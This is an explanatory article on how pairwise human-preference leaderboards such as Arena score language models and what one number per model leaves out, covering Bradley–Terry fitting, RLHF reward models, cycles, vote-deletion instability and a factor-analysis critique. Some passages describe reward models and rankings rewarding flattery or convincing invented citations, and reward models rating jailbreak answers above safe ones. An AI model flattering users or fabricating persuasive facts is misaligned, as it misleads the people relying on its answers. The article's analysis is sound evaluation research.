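# What pairwise human preference rankings of language models leave out

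## What does a preference leaderboard measure?

A preference leaderboard ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by people's choices between pairs of answers. The largest is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors compare two answers without knowing which models produced them, and a formula turns their choices into one score per model. AI companies widely cite these scores and train their models on similar votes.

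Most testing of language models relies on benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's main research paper, gives three reasons for wanting an alternative: fixed questions do not resemble open-ended use, they can leak into the text that models train on, and for many complex tasks nobody can write a definitive answer key. Voting needs no answer key, because the voter supplies the standard of judgement. This is the method's great strength, but it also leads to most of the doubts about it, since the voter never has to state that standard.

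### One vote

The voter writes a prompt, such as a request for help with a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Two answers appear side by side without model names. A voter who can't yet decide can continue the conversation with both models. The voter then picks the better answer or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but Arena excludes those votes from the ranking, according to its *FAQ*.

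Voters decide for themselves what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues asked them to compare answers instead of marking each out of ten because they saw no way to hold so many people to one grading standard. The judgements are also quick. In the data up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and answers averaged 269 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or perhaps two hundred words of English. Voters don't have to check facts or run code before they vote.

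*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes that Arena collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. The answer labelled A won 35.8% of the votes and the answer labelled B won 36.7%; the remaining 27.5% were ties, including "both are bad". The near-even split suggests that an answer's position on the screen has little effect. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Jung and colleagues interpret these choices as arbitrary and therefore as noise. Some surely are, but some voters may have preferred one greeting to the other. The distinction matters because noise averages out over many votes, while a shared taste for friendly greetings does not.

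### From votes to a score

Arena's formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every model a number R and predicts the outcome of a vote from the gap between two of these numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose model A has a score of 1450 and model B a score of 1400. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75. The predicted chance that A wins is therefore 1/1.75, or about 57%. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, 100 points give 64%, and 400 points give 91%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score of 1450 can't be interpreted without other models' scores to compare it with. Adding 200 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged.

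To find the scores, a computer starts from a guess and calculates the probability that the formula assigns to each recorded vote. The penalty for each vote is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.56 when a 57% favourite wins and 0.85 when the favourite loses. The computer adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with base e instead of 10, and multiplying their scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them to the scale above. They weight the votes so that pairs of models that meet often do not dominate the result. They also give each score a margin of error and rank one model above another only when the two margins do not overlap, so several models can share a rank.

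*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first ranking using Elo ratings, a system from chess, and many people still call the scores "Elo scores". An Elo rating changes after every game, so it depends on the order of the games. Switching to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes together, made the ratings much more stable, according to a 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site.

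A Bradley–Terry score estimates how often a model will win votes against other models, given the people who visit the site and the prompts they submit. It doesn't show why voters chose as they did, and reducing all the votes to one number per model discards other information too.

### From student project to company

Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its first leaderboard covered 24 April to 1 May 2023. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The founders turned the project into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in 2025, and adopted the present name in January 2026. In June 2026 the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and had over 10 million visitors a month. Arena now ranks image, video and coding tools as well as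 chatbots, and since October 2026 it has published a separate index of how models behave when they carry out long tasks on their own.

The same post announced annualised revenue of $100 million, which *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributed to paid evaluations. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in its Series B funding round in October 2026. LMArena launched the paid service in September 2025, and its announcement, *AI Evaluations*, lists "enterprises, model labs, and developers" as customers. Arena therefore sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. It promises to rank every released model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and it has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

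Besides ranking models, Arena can help developers choose which version of a model to release, even before anyone trains a model on the votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a developer to enter several unreleased versions under anonymous labels. Once a version has enough votes for a stable rating, at least 1,000, Arena gives the developer the result privately. It also shares conversation data. If the developer then releases a version, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

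One of the smaller platforms like Arena is compar:IA, which the French government runs. It uses the same type of blind comparison and a Bradley–Terry ranking, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026, *compar:IA*). The platform had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on conversations in French.

### The same equation in training

A language model first learns from a vast body of text. Its developer then adjusts it towards answers that people like, and the classic way of doing so is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their votes to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. If the two answers get the numbers r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

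P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, in its natural-base form, and the developer fits it by reducing the same penalty. A reward model gives a number to each answer, whereas a leaderboard gives one number to each model. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same equation without a separate reward model. Termignon and colleagues name both methods as uses for the votes that compar:IA collects.

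Ranking and training therefore miss many of the same errors. Suppose an answer cites a court ruling that does not exist, and the voter does not notice. The invention doesn't lower the model's leaderboard score or train the reward model to penalize invented rulings. If the ruling made the answer more convincing, both the leaderboard score and the reward for such answers go up. The overlap is only partial, because developers often pay their raters and give them written instructions, and they add other training signals, such as automatic tests of whether code runs.

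Arena reported in October 2026 that it had trained image generators on 5 million votes from its own leaderboard, combined with rewards from explicit checklists. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, climbed to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. The checklists contributed to the climb, but Arena's voters supplied both training data for the model and the votes that ranked it.

### Factors and loadings

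A single score can reflect several abilities at once. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many, and a school makes the easiest example. Three hundred pupils sit exams in algebra, physics, essay writing and history. Those who do well in algebra tend to do well in physics, and good essayists tend to get good marks in history, but algebra marks are a poor guide to essay marks. Two unobserved dimensions would explain this pattern, one to do with numbers and one to do with language. Statisticians call such a dimension a factor. A loading is the strength of the link between one exam and one factor, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. With invented figures:

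| Exam | Loading on the number factor | Loading on the language factor |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Physics | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Essay writing | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| History | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If the two factors are unrelated, the loadings predict how strongly marks in any two exams are correlated, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation should be 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or about 0.66, for algebra and physics, but only 0.17 for algebra and essay writing. The analysis starts from the real correlations and searches for the loadings that best reproduce them. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in marks that the factor accounts for, so the number factor explains about 72% of the differences in algebra marks.

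As with every result of this kind, the names "number" and "language" are the researcher's interpretation of the table, and someone else might name the factors differently. An ability also cannot show up as a factor if no exam tests it or if all the pupils do equally well on it.

When researchers apply factor analysis to language models, the models are the pupils and the benchmarks are the exams. They can add Arena scores as another exam, and the loadings then indicate which abilities those scores track. They can analyse raters' judgements in the same way, with answers as the pupils and marks for accuracy, clarity or warmth as the exams.

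### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. It depends on the claim as much as on the score, and the claims made for preference leaderboards differ. Termignon and colleagues present their leaderboard as a guide to what users prefer, and explicitly not to performance on particular tasks. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called "human satisfaction" the ultimate measure in slides about Chatbot Arena. Arena now describes its goal as "rigorously measuring model performance". The same votes could support a claim about what users prefer without supporting one about model performance.

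Psychologists and educational testers have several ways to check such a claim, four of which matter here. A test has content validity when its tasks cover the quality it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam made up only of fractions lacks it. Arena's tasks are the prompts its visitors type. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of these concerned programming and software, and that visitors had asked 205 times how many r's there are in "strawberry". compar:IA uses nearly the same voting procedure, but its mix of tasks is different. Many French schools use the site, and science, technology and education make up about 32% of its prompts.

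Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same quality. Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters, which supports Arena's validity and suggests that its voters do not click at random. But experts and crowd voters read the same two answers, so their agreement is not evidence about anything the answers do not show.

A score also needs discriminant validity, which means that it should not track qualities it is not supposed to measure. If a mathematics exam consists of long word problems, slow readers lose marks regardless of their mathematical ability. Similarly, the length, layout and flattery of responses may distort a leaderboard meant to measure how capable a model is, though they may be part of what is being measured if the leaderboard is meant only to show what people like.

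A score has criterion validity when it predicts an outcome outside the test, as a good entrance exam predicts first-year degree results. For a chatbot, such outcomes would include whether its code worked or its medical advice was sound. People usually vote in Arena before they know these outcomes. For example, a tenant who asks for a letter about a broken boiler chooses between two drafts before the landlord has read either.

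## What is lost when votes become one number?

Even if every voter read carefully and judged well, a single score per model would leave information out. Some of this loss follows from arithmetic alone. How much it matters in practice depends on the votes, which a single score may still summarise well.

### Equal scores for different models

Suppose voters judge models A and B on two kinds of prompt. On some, such as questions about tenancy law, they pick the more accurate answer. On others, such as requests for a birthday toast, they pick the answer with the better manner. A wins 90% of the accuracy contests and 33% of the manner contests. If accuracy decides 30% of all contests, A's overall share of wins is

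0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.33 = 0.50

The two models get the same score, although A is much more accurate and B much more pleasant. Two models that split both kinds of contest evenly would also get equal scores. If the models stay the same but the mix of prompts changes so that accuracy decides 60% of contests, A's share rises to 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.33, or 67%, which puts it about 125 points ahead on Arena's scale.

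Model A's overall score depends on how often it wins contests decided by accuracy, how often it wins contests decided by manner, and the share of each kind. Many combinations of these give the same score, so nobody can work them out from the score alone. Sorting the votes by topic helps only partly, since voters may still judge answers to a legal question by their manner.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how far the mix of prompts can move real ranks. They took about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models, found the language in which each model ranked highest, and added up to 10,000 copies of votes on prompts in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. For example, reka-core-20240501 went from 33rd to 18th with extra votes on Hungarian prompts. Grouping prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language moved models by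 up to 14 places. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect, because the researchers chose the best language for each model and accepted languages with as few as 20 votes, so the copying amplified lucky results along with real strengths. Arena's main text leaderboard also has more than 5 million votes, so moving it as far would take proportionally more added votes.

The obvious remedy is to give each model a separate strength for each category of task, such as coding or creative writing. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) describes a version of the formula that does this. The resulting table of strengths is harder to estimate than a single list, because each vote compares only two entries in the table.

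### Cycles

A single scale cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles can arise even when every voter is consistent. If one voter ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one. The philosopher Ramon Llull described such cycles in the thirteenth century, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). One person can also produce a cycle if different attributes decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out.

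The formula can also fail without a cycle, because it requires A's lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Suppose the results correspond to a lead of 80 points for A over B, 50 for B over C, and only 40 for A over C. If each pair counts equally, the closest scores are 40 for A, −10 for B and −30 for C. They imply leads of 50, 20 and 70, each off by 30 points. These scores put the models in the right order, but no set of scores can match all three results.

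In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) split any set of pairwise results in this way, into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder, and test whether the remainder is larger than chance would produce. The test works only if the models in some inconsistent trio have all been compared with one another. If each new model had been compared with just one older model, scores would fit the results perfectly and the test could not detect any inconsistency. Their method is mainly for numerical outcomes rather than votes, and they found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams.

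Arena seems to lose little by ignoring cycles. Researchers have built alternatives to Bradley–Terry that can represent them. The one in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), for example, describes each answer by several numbers and reduces to Bradley–Terry when there is only one. But Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that statistical models of this kind are almost no better than Bradley–Terry at predicting Arena votes they were not fitted to. Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency than a single ordering could explain, but they studied choices made by language models, for example between jokes or moral dilemmas, which are weak evidence about how people vote.

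### A change that every model shares

Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so someone has to choose a reference point for the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena set one older model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1,114 points. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead sets the average score to zero. It also shows that votes alone are enough to calculate a margin of error for the difference between two scores, but not for a single score.

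If every model on the leaderboard began to flatter its users more, or became slightly less accurate, and all by the same amount, no model would gain on any other and the scores would stay the same. Training many models on similar votes could cause this kind of shared drift.

Keeping an old, unchanged model in the contest is a partial safeguard because newer models can be compared with it. But a gain against the old model would show only that voters preferred the newer ones, and more flattery could raise their scores as much as more accuracy could.

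Arena collects one absolute judgement, the vote that both answers are bad. An analyst who counts this vote as a tie loses that information, because two bad answers then affect the scores exactly as two excellent answers that tied would.

### Voters with different aims

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that influences a vote but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as the voter's income or the instructions a rater received. They proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such votes ranks the options by their Borda count, provided that every pair is equally likely to be compared. An option's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of beating the other options.

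Combining votes into one score can produce an odd result. Suppose 60% of voters care most about accuracy and rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst. The other 40% care most about manner and rank them Y, Z, X. If voters compare each pair equally often, the votes and the best-fitting scores are as follows.

| Pair | Actual result | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins 60% | X wins 42% |
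| X against Z | X wins 60% | X wins 78% |
| Y against Z | Y wins 100% | Y wins 82% |

The Borda counts are 60% for X, 70% for Y and 20% for Z. Y comes first, about 53 rating points ahead of X, although a majority prefers X to each of its rivals. Removing Z, which is nobody's first choice, reverses the order and puts X 70 points ahead of Y.

Arena does not pair models evenly, but the weighting that Chiang and colleagues describe compensates for this, so its ranking should behave roughly like a Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues found signs that it does. Including or leaving out one family of models, such as all the Claude models, moved other models by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of these shifts, but not all. When the researchers added ten copies of a well-chosen model, one model rose from 19th place to 4th, though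 most models moved one to seven places.

Votes also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Perhaps 80% of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students on low incomes. The other 20% need the information badly. If mentioning the grant leaves each richer student 1 unit worse off and each poorer student 20 units better off (both figures are invented), the average gain is 3.2 units (−0.8 + 4), but the vote goes 80 to 20 against mentioning it. A reward model trained on these votes would score the less useful answer higher.

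Ignoring how strongly people feel can be useful, because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result. The scores can still put answers in order of average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But collecting more votes cannot show whether that condition holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of voter, and that people would have to rank three or more answers at once to make this possible.

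Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the effect in trained reward models. They used a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The model trained only on harmlessness votes did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%.

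The proposed fix is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the votes may reflect conflicting aims. In one version, ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

### What richer formulas add

The basic formula makes no prediction about ties, and Arena's method counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. The older Rao–Kupper model predicts a tie when two performances differ by less than a threshold. It uses the same threshold for every pair, which Ameli and colleagues found too crude for Arena's data. Their data covered 129 language models and 3,455 pairs, so a separate threshold for each pair would have added thousands of numbers. Their factored tie model instead gives each language model a short list of numbers and computes the threshold for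 a pair by combining the two models' lists.

Their second addition is covariance, the tendency of two models to do well and badly on the same prompts. The formula divides the gap between two models by the spread of that gap from prompt to prompt:

z = (μ_A − μ_B) / √s, where s = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Ignoring ties, the chance that A wins is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A's average lead is 0.4 and s is 1, A wins 60% of the time. If the two models rise and fall together so closely that s is 0.25, A wins 69% of the time with the same lead. A single score per model cannot represent that difference.

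Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 variants to about 1.37 million votes. They then refitted each variant to 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the typical error in the predicted number of wins, losses and ties for a pair of models. The two error columns cover different amounts of data, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Variant | Adjustable numbers | Error on the votes used for fitting | Error on unseen votes |
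|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper with one threshold | 130 | 77.3 | 52.8 |
| With 10 tie factors and 3 covariance factors | 1,935 | 21.1 | 32.0 |
| With 20 tie factors and 3 covariance factors | 3,225 | 17.9 | 55.8 |

The largest variant has the lowest error on the votes it was fitted to but the highest on unseen votes, which suggests that it has partly memorised the fitted votes. The middle variant cuts the error on unseen votes by 39%, but slightly worsens a second statistic, which compares predicted and actual probabilities. Nearly all of the cut comes from the tie factors, which bring the error down to 32.7 without any covariance. Adding covariance to the plain Bradley–Terry formula reduces the error on fitted votes from 29.7 to 17.4, but on unseen votes only from 27.4 to 27.1. Any two of the 30 variants rank at least 98% of pairs of models in the same order.

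Bakshi and colleagues got more out of the same idea by deciding in advance which models should resemble each other. In 1.8 million Arena votes, they found that contests between closely related models were more lopsided than the scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. For two versions of one model, the votes split as if the score gap were 37% larger. This is probably because near-copies share most of their strengths and faults, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. The scores are least accurate for the pairs a developer needs to compare when checking whether a new version beats the old one. A correction with four to six extra numbers roughly halved the error in the odds for related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

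### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to put a different model on top. Their method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and then recalculates the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

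Both deleted votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets affect scores the most because a vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the result and the formula's prediction. A loss with a predicted probability of 10% has nine times the effect of one with a predicted probability of 90%.

This finding depends on choosing the two votes whose removal does the most to change the ranking. Removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were also nearly level, so their order meant little. In a basketball ranking, deleting 17 of 109,892 games similarly changed the top team. Arena lets models share a rank when their margins of error overlap, which deals with part of the problem, but Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where a sole leader lost that status after a few deletions.

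More votes per model do not guarantee a stable order. GPT-4-1106-preview's rank was unstable even though it had taken part in more contests than any other model. Better-chosen questions may help. The most stable ranking in the study came from MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes.

### How well one number fits

The best defence of a single score is that it predicts most match-ups well. Bakshi and colleagues tested this without fitting any scores. For each pair of models, they used results against shared opponents to estimate the log-odds of one beating the other, then compared the estimate with the pair's own contests. If one score per model were enough, actual log-odds plotted against estimated log-odds would have a slope of 1. For unrelated models, the slope was 0.99. Together with the small gains from allowing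 for cycles and covariance, this is good evidence that Arena's votes lie close to a single scale.

The fit is not perfect. For two versions of the same model, the slope was 1.28. Adding three parameters for family relationships improved the fit by 177.6 on a standard test statistic, compared with an average of about 3 expected by chance. The results also scattered more widely than the formula allows. Bakshi and colleagues measured a scatter ratio of 1.71 in the 2024 data and 1.13 in a smaller set from 2025; a ratio of 1 would mean no more scatter than chance. A large cyclic remainder, or a richer formula that predicted unseen votes much better, would indicate a more serious problem.

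Poor accuracy on individual votes would not prove the formula wrong, because even perfect scores would often predict the wrong winner. When two models are 50 points apart, the favourite should win only 57% of the time. In practice, the observed limit on accuracy is about 66%.

Scores can fit the votes well and still lose the information described earlier. When A and B each win half their contests, a prediction of 50% is exactly right, whether the two models are alike or one is accurate and the other charming. A pair of scores can also perfectly fit the students' 80–20 vote against mentioning the Pell Grant.

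## Which capabilities does a model's Arena rank track?

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen et al., 2025) describes two models with nearly equal Arena scores (1322 and 1316) but widely different abilities, as measured by eight factors that the researchers extracted from benchmark scores. The researchers then compared each factor with Arena rank and concluded that voters reward broad comprehension and factual recall, give little credit for precision or deep reasoning, and penalise care about bias. These conclusions rest on only 13 models, too few to support most of them.

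### Sixty models and 44 tasks

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 public tasks. In 25 of the tasks, the model picks a label or an option, for example to say whether two questions mean the same thing. In the other 19, it writes something, such as a summary. The researchers tried three wordings of each prompt and averaged the results. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded most of the written answers. The researchers then put the scores from all the tasks on a common scale, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task.

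The open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The commercial models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many Arena prompts concern programming, but none of the 44 tasks is a coding benchmark, so the analysis could not reveal a coding factor.

### Principal axis factoring

Models differ from one another on every task. Principal axis factoring splits those differences into a part that the task shares with other tasks and a part peculiar to it:

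R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

R is the table of correlations between tasks. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each task and a column for each factor. Multiplying Λ by its transpose, Λᵀ, gives the correlations that the factors imply. Ψ contains each task's uniqueness, the share of its variance that the factors don't explain. The rest is the task's communality, which equals the sum of its squared loadings.

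Suppose there are three tasks, A, B and C, and one factor. The correlations are 0.72 between A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C.

1. Guess each task's communality. The usual starting point is the share of its differences that the other tasks can predict, here 0.59 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.42 for C.
2. Write these guesses on the diagonal of R, in place of the 1s that stand for each task's correlation with itself.
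3. Find the loadings that best reproduce the altered table.
4. Square the loadings to get new communalities, and go back to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

The loadings converge to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their pairwise products equal the three correlations exactly (for instance, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Task C's communality is 0.49, so about half of the variance in C scores is not shared with the other two tasks.

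Principal component analysis, the main alternative, leaves the 1s on the diagonal and so fits its components to all the differences on each task, including those peculiar to that task. In this example it gives loadings of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, which imply a correlation of 0.73 between B and C. The real correlation is 0.56, so task C looks more closely related to the others than it is.

With several factors, infinitely many tables of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, so researchers have to choose one. Maimon and colleagues used varimax rotation, which favors factors with a few large loadings and many small ones. Such factors are easier to name, but varimax splits any general ability across several factors because it disfavors a factor with large loadings on every task.

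The researchers kept eight factors. They used Kaiser's rule, which retains any factor that accounts for more of the differences than one average task does, and required the factors together to account for 85% of the total. Language models then suggested names for the factors based on the tasks with the largest loadings, and the researchers edited the suggestions.

### The eight factors

| Factor | Tasks with the largest loadings |
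|---|---|
| General language understanding | Spotting paraphrases (QQP 0.86, MRPC 0.85), judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB 0.83) |
| Entailment and bias | Deciding whether one text answers or implies another (QNLI 0.92, RTE 0.89), social stereotypes (BBQ 0.73), a broad knowledge exam (MMLU 0.64) |
| Long documents | Questions about a text (CoQA 0.88, SQuAD 0.85), news summaries (XSum 0.86), questions that need two articles (HotpotQA-FullWiki 0.84) |
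| Truthful instruction following | Open questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
| Domain knowledge | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ 0.84), medical exams (MedQA 0.80), elementary science (OpenBookQA 0.68) |
| Social and ethical judgement | Toxic comments (CivilComments 0.38), MMLU (0.33) |
| Precision and fidelity | Faithful summaries (SQuALITY 0.78), competition mathematics (MATH 0.49) |
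| Graduate-level reasoning | Graduate science questions (GPQA 0.68), synthetic reasoning problems (0.42) |

The factors changed little when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random or left out any single task. This is good evidence that the pattern is stable in this set of models and tasks, but it doesn't show that the factors are named correctly, and some names look doubtful. The largest task loading on "social and ethical judgement" is only 0.38, so the factor accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores on even that task. The top scorers on "graduate-level reasoning" are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model that would be a poor choice for graduate physics.

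The second oddity probably arises because the method treats the factors as unrelated to one another. A model's score on this factor therefore depends on how far its results on tasks such as GPQA exceed what its other results would predict. A weak model can get the highest score if it does unexpectedly well on those tasks.

### The comparison with Arena

Thirteen of the 60 models also had Arena scores. Maimon and colleagues ranked these models by the average of their eight factor scores, and the rank correlation with Arena was 0.73. The correlation was higher, about 0.86, when they used a plain average of the task scores, and about 0.97 when they used only one task, HotpotQA-FullWiki. Its questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, need facts from two Wikipedia articles.

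When the researchers repeated the analysis with principal components, the correlation fell to 0.28. They attribute the drop to this method mixing shared differences with task-specific ones, but a plain average also mixes them and reached 0.86. A more likely cause is that several components were averaged equally. Reversing a component's sign doesn't change how well it fits, so the average depends partly on arbitrary choices of sign. It also gives minor components as much weight as the main one.

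Maimon and colleagues also compared each of the eight factors with Arena separately and sorted them into four patterns. The intervals in this table come from the standard approximation for 13 models.

| Factor | Rank correlation with Arena | Rough 95% interval | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.90 | Rewarded |
| Domain knowledge | 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.88 | Rewarded |
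| Long documents | 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.79 | Depends on the prompts |
| Social and ethical judgement | 0.39 | −0.21 to 0.77 | Depends on the prompts |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 | −0.31 to 0.73 | Under-recognised |
| Truthful instruction following | 0.25 | −0.35 to 0.70 | Depends on the prompts |
| Precision and fidelity | 0.12 | −0.46 to 0.63 | Under-recognised |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 | −0.94 to −0.47 | Penalised |

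Most individual tasks in the two rewarded factors also correlate strongly with Arena. The correlation is 0.86 for IMDB, 0.82 for OpenBookQA and 0.81 for MedQA. Maimon and colleagues infer that voters readily notice comprehension and confident recall.

They call precision and graduate-level reasoning under-recognised because, in their view, voters prefer fluency, brevity and confidence to qualities that take careful checking. The tasks behind these two factors differ in how strongly they correlate with Arena. The correlation is strong for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) but weak for GPQA.

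The researchers argue that the prompt-dependent factors cover abilities that Arena's visitors seldom use. Few people paste in a long report and ask for a summary, so Arena rarely tests how well a model does this. The values for long-document tasks range from 0.32 for CoQA to 0.97 for HotpotQA.

Entailment and bias is the only factor with a negative correlation, and its main tasks also correlate negatively (−0.83 for RTE, −0.76 for BBQ and −0.52 for QNLI). Maimon and colleagues suggest that models with these strengths give cautious or rigid answers, which voters find less helpful.

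### What 13 models can show

The main correlation of 0.73 has a rough 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.91, so the true correlation could be anywhere from modest to very strong. When Maimon and colleagues left out one model at a time, the correlation stayed near 0.72, so no single model produced the result. A different set of 13 models could still have given a quite different correlation.

Five of the eight separate intervals include zero. The published p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce such a result, make the evidence look stronger than it is. For long documents, the researchers report a p-value of 0.041, but a correlation of 0.42 among 13 models gives about 0.15 on the usual two-sided test.

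The four patterns are also hard to tell apart. The interval for graduate-level reasoning covers most of the interval for general language understanding, so the data do not establish that voters reward one more than the other. A study would need roughly 50 models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.29 from one of 0.70. Graduate-level reasoning is said to be under-recognised, while truthful instruction following is said to depend on the prompts, yet graduate-level reasoning has the slightly higher correlation. The two patterns differ only in their explanation, and either explanation would fit both factors. For example, Arena's visitors may seldom ask graduate-level science questions, just as they seldom paste in long documents.

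HotpotQA's correlation of 0.97 is too high to be pure luck, but it is inflated by being picked as the highest of 44 results. If ten tasks each had a true correlation of 0.85 with Arena and their errors were independent, the highest of the ten in a sample of 13 models would typically be about 0.94. Maimon and colleagues conclude that skill at this kind of question heavily influences Arena's votes, but the correlation would look the same if HotpotQA were simply a good test of these 13 models' general ability.

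Another problem with applying the factors to Arena is that the loadings come from the full set of 60 models and probably do not describe the 13 on Arena very well. HotpotQA has a loading of 0.84 on the long-document factor and a correlation of 0.97 with Arena. If both figures held for the same models, the factor's own correlation with Arena would have to be at least about 0.68, because two variables that both correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. The reported figure is 0.42. This calculation is approximate because it mixes rank correlations with ordinary ones, but the gap is large.

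The factors may describe newer models even less accurately. Maimon and colleagues fitted the factors to 48 earlier models, then used them to reconstruct the scores of later ones. The error was 0.32 to 0.42 for the later models, compared with 0.10 for the earlier ones.

### Does Arena penalise caution?

The correlation of −0.81 is the strongest in the table, positive or negative, and its interval is well away from zero. Something about this factor is associated with a low Arena rank, but the correlation is doubtful evidence that voters dislike caution.

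The argument for that step relies mainly on BBQ. Many of its questions invite a guess based on a stereotype when the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model trained to give that answer might also disappoint a voter who wanted a definite reply.

But the tasks behind this factor require labels or choices, so they don't measure how cautious a model sounds in conversation, and Maimon and colleagues did not compare the wording of the models' Arena answers. The negative correlation may have a simpler explanation. The top scorers on this factor are Falcon-7B-Instruct and two versions of Koala, small chatbots from 2023 that the researchers say were trained on many examples resembling these tasks. Such models would rank low on Arena because stronger ones beat them at most things. If a few of the 13 models were like this, the correlation would be negative even if no voter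 minded caution.

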